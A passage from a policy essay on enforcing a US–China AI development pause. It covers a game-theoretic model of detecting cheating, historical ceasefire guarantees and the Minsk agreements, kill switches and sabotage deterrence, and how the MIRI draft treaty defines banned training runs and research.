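A follower that starts cheating on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to discover the cheating would be in time if it began on the first day, but if it began at month 12, the follower would already have overtaken the leader. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating faster as the pause goes on.

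The leader also needs time to restart. Gan defines the response window as the catch-up time minus the restart time, and for his main results he assumes that restarting is immediate. This assumption is optimistic because a company may have to reassemble its teams and free up chips it is using to serve customers.

In another respect his assumptions are pessimistic. He assumes the follower's secret programme runs at the full strength of its normal research, as if inspectors had no control over its declared data centres. A project limited to a small stock of hidden chips would take longer.

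The catch-up time in the model shrinks during the pause because compute grows. It would stay the same if neither country added chips. This is a strong argument for limiting new chips, as Plan A does, and against a pause that stops training but lets both countries keep building data centres. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the pause in Gan's example would stop being workable at month 10.9 instead of 18.9.

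### What it costs to deter cheating

To find those dates, Gan asks whether two self-interested governments would accept enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. In his model, each government values survival at 1 and full control of whatever the AI race decides at 4. The two would share that control equally after a pause or an open race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

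If both keep the pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the game between A and B. Gan measures monitoring by the average monthly rate at which inspectors would uncover a secret programme. At a rate of 0.05, they would take 20 months on average to find one. If the rate is *m* and the response window is *w* months, the chance that a programme goes undetected for the whole window is e^(−*mw*).

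A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other side doesn't notice in time. If the other side notices, it restarts development and both get 1.0. Keeping the pause is worth 2.5, so cheating stops being attractive when the chance of escaping notice falls to (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 68 percent. That requires *mw*, the monitoring rate times the response window, to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The monitoring rate needed to deter cheating is therefore 0.383 divided by the window, which is 0.032 findings a month for a 12-month window.

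The governments will also accept only so much monitoring. A pause is worth 1.5 more to each of them than a race, and Gan subtracts 27 from the pause's value for each unit of *m*, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. That rate is just enough to deter cheating when the window is 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but the governments would prefer a race to the amount of monitoring required.

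At the threshold, a country that cheats still has a 68 percent chance of success. The monitoring only makes cheating unattractive to a government that weighs the gamble as Gan does. A reckless government, or one that thought it could fool the inspectors, might still cheat. Keeping the chance of success at or below 10 percent requires *m* to be at least ln(10)/*w*, or about 0.19 findings a month at the start.

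| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Findings a month needed to hold its success below 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 0.27 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 0.32 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.40 |

Every figure in the last column is far above the 0.056 that the governments will pay for. Even at the start, they would accept the last column's figure only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes. People who fear that one secret success would be a disaster will want the figures in the last column, while governments bargaining over cost may settle for those in the column before it.

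Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he does not present month 18.9 as a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The result is very sensitive to the cost of monitoring, the payoffs and the time needed to restart. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would be workable until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the pause could not begin. If an unanswered breakout were worth more than about 3.9, rather than the 3.2 he assumes, the governments would not pay for enough monitoring even on the first day. With a restart delay of two months, the pause would be workable only until month 10.9.

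He also assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it. In his own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the top of the scale first. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can exploit its temporary lead, for example by using its better model for a cyberattack. If all that matters is who reaches the top first, the follower gains much less by cheating.

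Gan leaves out false accusations and the secrets that inspections might expose, both of which would make a deal harder. His game also covers only one round of decisions, and two governments that expected to deal with each other for decades might cooperate more easily. Even where a pause is workable, both countries may race because each expects the other to.

### Rivals that are close together

In Gan's main example, the follower is weak. Its own research moves only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, and the rest of its progress comes from the leader. He also tries stronger followers that are still six months behind.

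| Follower's compute for its own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which the pause is workable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 percent | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| About 7 percent | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| About 18 percent | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 50 percent, with no learning from the leader | 6.0 months | Never |
| 100 percent, with no learning from the leader | 4.4 months | Never |

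China probably belongs below the first row. By Epoch AI's central estimates, it has about 9 percent of the world's AI compute, which is at least a tenth of the US share. If both countries used the same share of their compute for research, and used it equally well, the pause in Gan's example would be workable for less than eight months. This comparison is rough because compute is only one part of research. Cheaper monitoring would help most here. At half the assumed cost, even a follower with as much compute as the leader could start a pause.

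But if the two countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. No amount of monitoring can deter cheating if any lead is decisive, so a deal is possible only if a lead must be long to be decisive. In Gan's example, a pause between equals never works if a lead of six months of full-speed progress is decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress, the pause is workable until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

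The leader might also be the one that cheats. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that time shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the main example also ends at month 12.4. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask about this case, since the United States has far more chips it could use to cheat.

The result also depends on what each side expects from a race. If the leader would end up with 55 percent of control instead of half, the follower gains less from the pause and has more reason to cheat. The last workable month falls from 18.9 to 10.8, and at 60 percent it falls to 2.9. American chip controls could therefore both help and hurt a pause. They slow China down, which gives the United States longer to respond, but they may also convince Beijing that the pause locks in a bad position. Gan reports the two effects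 separately and does not work out which is larger.

### Whether the threat to restart is credible

In Gan's example, the threat to restart is believable because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait.

His general condition compares what a country recovers by restarting with what it risks. In the example, restarting recovers half of the control. That half is worth 2, and the country has a 60 percent chance of surviving, so the expected gain is 1.2. Restarting also means spending an extra 0.6 on development and raising the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 40 percent, which lowers the chance of survival by 0.2. These losses total 0.8, which is less than 1.2, so the country is better off restarting.

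If the risk from an open race were above about 53 percent, with everything else unchanged, the country would rather wait, so the follower could cheat without fear of a response. A government convinced that a race would end in disaster therefore cannot deter cheating by threatening to race, and would need some other penalty.

The simulated risks in Gan's scenario fall in this range. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent if both countries race from the start. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, once safety research during the pause has made a race less dangerous. The pause is workable from then until month 10.4. But if AI is much safer, the governments gain too little from a pause to justify monitoring. At a 28 percent risk from a race, for example, the pause is workable for only the first few days.

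### Terms that buy more time

Gan suggests that an agreement could also require both countries to do the same safety research and let inspectors check it. This would make the pause safer, so each government would have more to lose by ending it. In his main example, cutting the risk during the pause from 10 to 6.8 percent raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. A window of 5.4 months is then long enough, and the pause is workable until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. This holds if the extra inspections raise the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

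The leader could gain time by guarding its methods. If the follower learned from the leader half as fast, the catch-up time at the start would rise from 12 to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would instead raise it to 13.5 months. A pause could therefore include tighter security at the leading laboratories, which intrudes on the follower less than chip controls do.

Shorter terms would help too. If a pause is due to end before the follower could catch up, cheating cannot put the follower ahead, even if nobody detects it. In Gan's main example, any first term shorter than 12 months meets this condition, including the six-month pause that opens Plan A. The governments could then renew the pause, but a second term that began after a year would have to be shorter than 8.6 months, and later terms shorter still unless the governments had limited new chips. Inspections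 would remain worthwhile because the follower could still narrow the gap by cheating during a term.

But short pauses leave less time for safety research. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent. Both figures assume that the first country to reach the top of the scale can end the danger from the other country's AI. If it cannot, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79 percent, so the two governments would also have to agree on how to develop AI after the pause.

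## Guarantees and what follows a breach

Having time to respond to a breach deters cheating only if the potential cheater expects somebody to respond. After some wars, an outside power has promised to act if either side breaks the agreement. Charap and colleagues report that such explicit guarantees may be associated with lasting peace, but they are so rare in wars between states that researchers have very few cases to study. They are also hard to count, because a guarantor may make its promise in a separate document from the ceasefire.

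### Belgium, South Korea and Israel

Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830. In agreements of 1831 and 1839, Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia guaranteed it as an independent and neutral state. This protected the Belgians from their former Dutch rulers and gave the great powers one less country to fight over. Peace lasted 75 years. In August 1914 Germany, the successor to one of the guarantors, Prussia, invaded Belgium. The guarantee had not deterred the attack, but Britain upheld it by entering the First World War. The German chancellor reportedly called the treaty a scrap of paper, the phrase in the title of Fortna's study.

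South Korea got its promise from the United States on 1 October 1953, two months after the armistice. In their Mutual Defense Treaty, each country declared that it would act, following its own constitutional processes, to meet the common danger if anyone attacked the other in the Pacific area. The United States had fought in the war, so it was hardly a third party. North Korea has since killed South Koreans in raids and shelling, but the most important test of the promise would be another invasion, and that has not happened. American troops stayed in South Korea, which made the promise easier to believe because an invader would probably have to fight them too.

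The third promise was only a promise to consult. Charap and colleagues write that in September 1975 the United States committed itself to "remedial action" if Egypt violated the Sinai agreement with Israel. But in the text, printed in the State Department's *Memoranda of Agreement*, Washington was only "prepared to consult with Israel" about what a violation meant and what remedy might be possible. If a world power threatened Israel, Washington likewise had only to consult promptly about what help it could give.

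The Americans made firmer commitments about things they controlled. They would vote against any Security Council resolution they judged harmful to the agreement. Israel was giving up Egyptian oilfields that supplied 4.5 million tons in 1975, so for five years the United States would help it obtain oil if it could not buy enough elsewhere. The two governments would also complete, within two months if possible, a plan for supplying Israel's forces in an emergency. These promises helped compensate Israel for what it gave up, whether or not Egypt ever broke the agreement.

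Egypt had only two minor violations on record and never seriously tested the consultation clause. The clause lapsed when Egypt and Israel made peace in March 1979, according to a later memorandum reproduced in the Center for Israel Education's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2014).

When no war follows a guarantee, the guarantee may have prevented one or may not have been needed, so these cases can't show how much the promises in Korea and the Sinai did to prevent war. In all three cases, the guarantors had strong reasons of their own to care about the outcome. An AI pause would need guarantors with a similar stake in it.

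### Peacekeepers

Researchers have many more cases of peacekeeping to study. Fortna examined wars from 1947 to 1997, both between and within states, and found that peace lasted longer where peacekeepers were present, even after accounting for the possibility that missions go to unusually easy or hard cases. Later studies have largely found the same, though they deal mostly with civil wars.

Peacekeepers often have too few weapons to stop an army, but a side that accepts them shows commitment, as it does by accepting observers. Charap and colleagues point out that expelling peacekeepers is a visible warning. Peacekeepers lose much of their value once war has broken out around them, so a new mission tends to help more than one that has already failed.

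Resident inspectors could do something similar in an AI pause. If a government expelled 20 engineers stationed at a data centre, the other side would know at once that something was wrong, even though nobody would expect the engineers to stop a training run by force. The United Nations is unlikely to employ them, because its missions are rarer in conflicts between powerful states and the United States and China can each veto one.

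### Penalties without a guarantor

No outside power can compel both the United States and China to keep an agreement. Like the powers that guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, they would be the states strong enough to enforce the deal and also the ones most able to break it.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the two countries could make a deal anyway. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She would settle for making cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that both governments find it rational to comply. The two rivals, or countries they depend on, would have to impose those consequences.

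A penalty has to take effect before the cheater has won. The cheater also has to believe that someone would impose it, and a false alarm must not set off a disaster.

### Resuming development

The simplest penalty for a breach is to resume training, which requires no third country or special equipment. In Gan's model, the threat is believable only while the injured country would rather race than keep waiting. A false alarm would interrupt the pause without destroying anything. Both countries could stop again after clearing up the mistake, but developers would keep whatever they had learned in the meantime.

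But it may come too late if both countries have been adding chips. Tom Davidson calculates the effect for Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under the plan, the world's AI compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold steps, so an explosion would be about 25 times (5 × 5) faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year with the chips of 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

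Davidson compares the accumulated chips to dry tinder. Plan A's public research adds to the risk, because a cheater could immediately use every published algorithm that regulators had judged too dangerous. A rival that took a few days to notice the breach might not have time to restart its own work.

### Kill switches and data centres abroad

Plan A deals with this danger by letting each country destroy the other's new chips. Daniel Kokotajlo described two ways to do it in his interview with 80,000 Hours. The chips could require a regular code from the rival country, so that either country could disable the other's chips by withholding the code. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, while China built its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's data centres, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips first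 to prevent their capture.

Kokotajlo would use both methods, since someone might hack the codes. He wants the data centres abroad because Chinese missiles hitting sites near Washington could easily start a world war. Seizing a building in Mongolia would be less provocative, though he admits it could still lead to war.

The host countries would have to agree. Kokotajlo thinks some would be keen, because they could ask for money, a share of the data centres and the right to see what happened inside. They would also gain the power to shut the sites down. Mongolia and Canada would be a little like guarantors, although each borders a superpower.

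Davidson doubts the destruction would be fast enough. A cheater could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, send troops to defend its data centres, and copy its new model elsewhere before losing the chips. He suggests keeping each country's forces well away from the country that hosts its sites. That becomes harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up and built some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

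He worries most that the injured country would decide not to act. In nuclear deterrence, a country does not attack because the other would strike back. Here the same fear of retaliation would protect the cheater, because a country that destroyed the cheater's chips would expect to lose its own. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the injured country would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots. If the cheater did the same, both could lose most of their physical economies.

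China would have an extra reason to hesitate. In Plan A's version of 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. Both also store chips out of the other's reach, in the proportions that existed before the deal, when the United States had 80 percent and China had 8 percent. If China punished American cheating and the United States retaliated, the American advantage in chips would rise from less than 2:1 to 10:1. Punishing China would improve the United States' relative position, so the American threat would be more believable than the Chinese one, as Chinese negotiators would surely notice before signing.

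Kokotajlo agrees that using the switch would cause huge losses, and he wants it to, so that nobody destroys data centres over a tariff. A government that was frightened enough would accept those losses. If it wasn't, he argues, the danger was probably small enough for ordinary diplomacy to handle.

Suppose a government counts being overpowered by a rival's AI as a loss of 100 and losing its own data centres as a loss of 30. If destroying the chips would remove the danger but also mean losing those data centres, the government should do it only when it thinks the chance of being overpowered is above 30 percent. As its economy comes to depend on AI, the loss from giving up the data centres might rise to 60, and the government would then tolerate a chance of up to 60 percent. The threat to destroy the chips therefore becomes less believable just as the accumulated chips make cheating more dangerous.

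A high threshold does protect against false alarms, which are likely here. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas governments would have to judge an AI advance with the help of experts who disagree. It adds that a government might use the switch for an unrelated reason, such as its rival's economy depending more on AI than its own. One of Plan A's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be significantly better than none.

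Most alarms could be false, as could most of inspectors' accusations. Suppose a dangerous breach has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any month. Suppose also that monitors detect 90 percent of breaches but raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the months without one. After an alarm, the chance that a breach has occurred is about 15 percent. A government that acts only when that chance reaches 30 percent would wait for more evidence.

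Davidson suggests that hesitation could be overcome by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the response faster and the threat more credible, but the systems would need to be extraordinarily accurate. At the error rate in the example, there would be a 46 percent chance of a false alarm in the first year of a pause, even if both sides complied fully.

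He leans towards a different plan, in which both countries stop adding chips and let algorithms improve slowly. They could add chips later if that proved safer, whereas nobody would want to scrap data centres already running. Although Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, he still prefers his own version because people can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm.

### Countries that supply the chip industry

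The nearest thing to an outside guarantor may be the few countries the chip industry can't do without, chiefly the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which makes most of the high-speed memory. They could promise to cut off whichever country broke the pause. Plan A instead has the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips.

A cut-off after a false alarm would do limited harm, because suppliers could deliver the missing goods later. But a cut-off would work slowly. A cheater would keep the chips it already had, which could be enough for the earlier 17-day training run. The world's AI compute doubles about every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by 80,000 Hours. If a country's compute had been growing at that rate, it would take seven months without new chips to fall to half of what it would otherwise have been.

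The threat would also be hard to use against either country. Export controls already keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, so the suppliers have less left to withhold. They could do far more damage to the United States, but Beijing would have little reason to expect them to. Astral Codex Ten describes the chip-making countries other than the two powers as "client states kept on very short leashes", and Taiwan in particular relies on American support against China. If the suppliers sold China more during the pause, they could threaten to stop, but Americans who fear that China would use a pause to catch up would object to the sales.

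### Sanctions that return automatically

In *How a Ceasefire Agreement Can Bolster Ukraine’s Security—and NATO’s, Too*, Paul Stares of the Council on Foreign Relations recommends a "snap-back" clause that would quickly restore sanctions if Russia violated a ceasefire. He would also invite China and India to become diplomatic guarantors. Russia depends on both economically, so it would risk more by breaking an agreement they had endorsed. Both measures could be adapted to an AI pause, with large trading partners of the United States and China as guarantors.

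The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a snap-back clause. Once a party complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. That 30-day wait is longer than the 17-day training run, and governments may take years to complain. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, after the United States had left it, but Britain, France and Germany did not trigger the snap-back until August 2025.

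Sanctions on the United States or China would cost the countries imposing them far more than sanctions on Iran did, and outside pressure tends to fade. Governments could lift sanctions after a false alarm, but the accused country might already have retaliated. Sanctions are better suited to slow, visible breaches, such as keeping inspectors out or building more data centres than the agreement allows.

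### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. They argued that any superpower would threaten to disable a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into lasting dominance, and that fear of this would discourage both from racing. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The means could range from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres and their power supply, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate.

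MAIM doesn't require an agreement between the two countries, but the parties to a pause could use it as a last resort, as they would under the MIRI draft if sanctions failed. A cyberattack prepared in advance might work quickly, but the attacker would still have to know where the project was and strike before the cheater stored a copy of the finished model elsewhere.

Critics doubt that the threat would be clear enough to deter. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond when someone crosses it, and that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also argues that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, lacks a clear red line. It is hard to say which training run or experiment should count as the equivalent of a missile launch.

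The two countries also see too little of each other's work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that one country could miss the signs of a decisive advance, or mistake normal activity for a threat and attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". It predicts that such a regime would be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving. It also warns of nuclear escalation, though it acknowledges that an open race would raise that danger too.

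Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage even if no one made it a policy, so governments should take steps to make the situation more stable. The original proposal includes announcing in advance how each side would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them. The likelihood of such threats is a good reason to plan for sabotage, but not to rely on it to enforce a pause. A country that attacked after a false alarm would commit an act of war against a rival that was keeping its word. Inspections would make such mistakes less likely, but they would also show each side exactly where to attack.

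Some researchers would rather make a rival's lead less dangerous. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

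Resilience could make a pause easier to enforce. In the earlier game, if better defences cut the payoff from undetected cheating from 10 to 4, the detection rate needed to deter it would fall from seven in eight to one in two. But a country whose data centres could withstand attack would also have less reason to fear sabotage if it cheated.

### Matching the penalty to the evidence

Stares thinks that no single provision would deter Russia but that several together might. In an AI pause, governments could begin with penalties they can reverse and save the destructive ones for strong evidence. The table continues the example in which one alarm means a 15 percent chance of a breach, on the assumption that further alarms come from independent sources, such as a power meter and a whistleblower.

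| Evidence | Chance of a real breach | A proportionate response |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 15 percent | Demand immediate access and hold back new chips |
| Two independent alarms | 77 percent | Restore sanctions and prepare to resume development |
| Three independent alarms | 98 percent | Resume development, or use the kill switch if the danger is great enough |

Refusing to let inspectors in could also count as an alarm, which would make it harder for a cheater to gain time by stalling.

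If each further check takes a week, a government needs two weeks after the first alarm to reach the last row. With the chips of 2030, Davidson's hypothetical intelligence explosion would take a year, so the government would have time to wait. By 2033 the explosion would be over within those two weeks, so the government would have to act on the first alarm, which has an 85 percent chance of being false. Limiting new chips during a pause would therefore also reduce the risk that one country punishes the other by mistake.

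## Specific terms and the settling of disputes

Nobody can punish a breach fairly until both sides agree on what counts as one. Suppose a company retrains its chatbot during a pause to stop it giving dangerous medical advice, and the new version also writes better code. Whether this is maintenance or a violation depends on the agreement's wording and on who has the authority to interpret it.

### Exact lines and formal texts

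Fortna found that more specific ceasefire agreements last longer. According to Charap and colleagues, she measured specificity by an agreement's length, and the effect remained when she controlled for other terms common in long agreements, such as demilitarized zones. Length is a crude measure because a page of diplomatic courtesies counts as much as a page of map coordinates. A long text may also reflect the negotiators' willingness to work through hard questions.

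Still, mediators report much the same from experience. If an agreement requires troops to withdraw by 1 June, one army may think it has to start withdrawing by then, while the other expects it to have finished. Ruohomäki (2025), in *Faltering ceasefires as substitutes for peace agreements*, writes that misunderstandings over such details often contribute to breakdowns, particularly when politicians want a way out. Questions that negotiators leave out as too sensitive tend to return as bigger problems.

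An exact ceasefire line prevents what strategists call salami tactics, in which one side gains ground in steps too small to fight over. Suppose an agreement tells both armies to stay at their "current positions", and one of them moves forward 50 metres a week. No single move is clearly a breach, but after a year that army has gained 2.6 km. If the agreement gives the line's coordinates, the other side can object to the first 50 metres. Fortna found that bouts of violence between India and Pakistan, and between Israel and Syria, decreased after agreements marked the lines clearly.

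Peace also tended to last longer after formal agreements than after informal, tacit or unilateral ones. Fortna suggests that a government that breaks a formal agreement also breaks international law and loses face with audiences at home and abroad. But governments that intend to keep their agreements may be more willing to sign formal ones. Exact terms are also only useful if someone can check compliance. The Korean arms clause was formal and very specific, but it failed within four years, partly because inspectors could not see most of what was crossing the border.

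### Joint commissions and mediators

Even a long agreement cannot cover every case, so the parties need a way to settle disputes. *Scraps of Paper?* lists joint commissions, in which representatives of both sides meet to deal with disputes, among the measures that affect how long peace lasts. For example, El Salvador and Honduras set up a detailed commission in 1980 to resolve their disputed boundary, which helped keep the peace. A government that stops attending meetings also warns the other side that something has changed.

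Continuing mediation by an outsider, by contrast, was associated with a higher risk of another war. Selection effects may explain some of the difference, but joint commissions may also work better because their members can order their own side to fix a problem, while a mediator can only ask. For an AI pause, this suggests that a standing body of American and Chinese engineers would be better than a respected third country that hosts rounds of talks.

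### How the Minsk agreements failed

The Minsk agreements show what can happen when negotiators leave out most of these things. Russian-backed separatists took up arms in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine in the spring of 2014. That April, diplomats from Ukraine, Russia, the United States and the European Union issued a joint statement of principles in Geneva. It failed, partly because the separatists rejected a deal they had not helped to negotiate.

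In September, representatives of Ukraine, Russia and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) met in Minsk. They produced a short protocol of principles and then a memorandum with some military details. This first agreement collapsed within five months. In February 2015, while Russian and separatist forces were attacking the transport hub of Debaltseve, the leaders of Ukraine, Russia, France and Germany negotiated a second agreement in 16 hours of overnight talks.

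The Minsk-2 agreement had 13 provisions in about 1,000 words. It called for a ceasefire, the withdrawal of heavy weapons, a new Ukrainian constitution that gave the separatist regions more power, local elections there, and finally the return of the border to Ukrainian control. Charap and colleagues attribute much of its failure to the text.

Minsk-2 left some of its most important terms undefined. It did not specify how or under what conditions the armies should withdraw their heavy weapons. It based a security zone on two lines of contact without giving coordinates for either, so the sides could disagree about whether a gun was in the wrong place. It required Ukraine to change its constitution by the end of 2015 but left unclear whether this still applied if the ceasefire never held. Minsk-2 also did not name Russia as a party to the conflict. Russia denied that its forces were involved,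 and the agreement gave it no obligations that it could be accused of breaking.

The OSCE's monitoring mission grew from 100 monitors to 689 and reported violations almost every day. It had no mandate to assign blame, and even if the monitors had named a culprit, no body existed to judge the case and no penalty would have followed. Charap and colleagues want a future agreement to correct this. Ruohomäki warns that monitors who hold the parties accountable lose their impartiality, and proposes that they report to a separate body instead. The two views are compatible if monitors establish where a shell came from and a commission decides what to do about it.

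Minsk did have a joint commission of Russian and Ukrainian officers, but it lacked a clear mandate. The officers gradually stopped coordinating, and the Russians left in December 2017. In other working groups, officials met without clear agendas or minutes and sometimes argued about what had happened at the previous meeting. So Fortna's result does not mean that every joint commission will work.

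The agreement had no revision clause either. The local elections were due by the end of 2015. When that became impossible, the four leaders extended the deadline by a year. The second deadline passed without an extension, and in 2019 the leaders reaffirmed their commitment to the elections without naming a date. All four countries stayed publicly committed to an agreement they were not carrying out, because France and Germany had staked their reputations on the process, Russia liked the terms as it interpreted them, and Ukraine depended on European support.

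Finally, the negotiators did not address the underlying dispute. Russia cared most about whether Ukraine would join the Western camp, but the agreements did not mention NATO. The argument moved instead to the timing of local elections. If Ukraine held them before it regained the border, Russia could control the result and gain lasting influence inside the country, so the timing affected Ukraine's sovereignty.

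Minsk-2 sharply reduced the fighting, but the conflict had killed more than 14,000 people by the time Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Minsk is evidence that vague terms let both sides neglect their obligations for years while each claims to be complying. The invasion itself should not be blamed on poor drafting, and Charap and colleagues accept that even the best agreement will not stop a determined aggressor.

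An AI pause could repeat several of these mistakes. If the text ignored chip controls, as Minsk ignored NATO, Chinese negotiators might fight over the definition of a chip cluster when their real complaint was American export policy. Charap and colleagues suggest handling such questions in separate, parallel talks so the ceasefire does not have to wait for them. They also advise drafting early and involving technical experts. After a frightening AI incident, two presidents might well agree on a page of principles overnight, much as the four leaders did in Minsk.

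### The numbers in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues have already written much of the detail that an AI agreement would need. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the number of operations instead. The table gives their three thresholds and how long it would take to reach each one on a small cluster and on the large cluster from the earlier examples.

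| Operations | Rule for runs above this size | Time on 16 H100 chips | Time on the 100,000-chip cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Banned | 2 years | 7 hours |
| 10²³ | Banned if the model existed before the agreement | 73 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²² | Inspectors must approve the run first | 1 week | 4 minutes |

Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. In 2025 that many H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

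The draft addresses some obvious tricks. A developer could make a run look smaller by using less precise arithmetic, so inspectors would count the total operations or their equivalent in a standard format, whichever was higher. Chips in different buildings would count as one cluster if fast connections linked them or if they worked on the same job. The draft would also bar owners from splitting up their chips or moving them between sites to stay under the limit.

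The thresholds are strict by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. The training run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations in the earlier examples would be 60 times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low partly to leave room for better methods, and they describe all their numbers as guesses that need more study.

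### Why a fixed number loses its meaning

As methods improve, developers can get a more capable model out of 10²⁴ operations each year. On the first day of the agreement, the 16 unmonitored chips would need two years for a run of that size, which makes cheating impractical. If methods improve threefold each year, the same chips would need eight months to produce an equally capable model after one year, and less than three months after two. At the tenfold rate that Epoch AI considers most likely, they would need about 73 days after one year.

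This can happen without anyone breaking the limit of 16 chips or the limit of 10²⁴ operations. Both stay in force while a small office becomes able to build the models they were supposed to prevent. The draft's ban on research is meant to slow this down, so the limits can only remain effective if people can also agree on what research is banned.

### Which research to ban

That ban is much harder to word precisely. The draft prohibits better training methods for general-purpose AI if they would "significantly increase model capabilities" or "dramatically reduce" the computation required. It also bans methods for training outside monitored facilities and the design of more efficient AI chips.

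Research can advance in small steps as easily as an army can. Five successive 20 percent savings in computation cut the total to about a third (0.8⁵ is about 0.33), as much as a full year of progress at the threefold rate, though most people would probably not call any one of those savings dramatic.

Safety research makes the boundary even harder to draw. A method that helps a model notice errors in its own reasoning would let people trust the model more, but it would also let the model work longer without help, making it more useful for building the next model. Banning the method would hold back the safety work that many supporters want a pause for. But a blanket exemption for safety would encourage developers to relabel other work as safety research, much as Russia labelled its troops in Georgia "peacekeepers".

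Scher and colleagues would give these decisions to a research division with a representative from each member country. The division would classify restricted research as either controlled, meaning it could continue under supervision, or prohibited. Researchers could ask for a ruling before they started. The paper compares the division to the US agency that decides which nuclear information is secret, including information that private companies produce.

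The draft has a more exact rule for training runs above 10²² operations, which could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors would not have to judge whether an unfamiliar method was dangerous, because any method missing from the list would be forbidden. This is easy to enforce, but a new safety technique would also be forbidden until the agreement's technical body added it to the list, and the United States and China could each veto the addition. The agreement would then delay some of the most useful safety work.

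### One update under two texts

The chatbot from the start of this section shows how much the wording matters. Suppose an American company retrains it with 5 × 10²² operations, which takes about 21 minutes on the 100,000-chip cluster. Its medical advice improves, and its score on a coding test rises from 70 to 74 percent.

Suppose first that the two governments have agreed only not to "develop more capable AI". Chinese officials hear about the coding score and call the update a breach. The Americans reply that it was a safety fix to an existing product. Monitors can confirm that the training took place, but they have no definition to judge it against and nobody to refer the case to. A few weeks later, a Chinese company makes its own safety fix using ten times as much computation. Each government can now cite an example of the other's bad faith, though neither has clearly broken the agreement.

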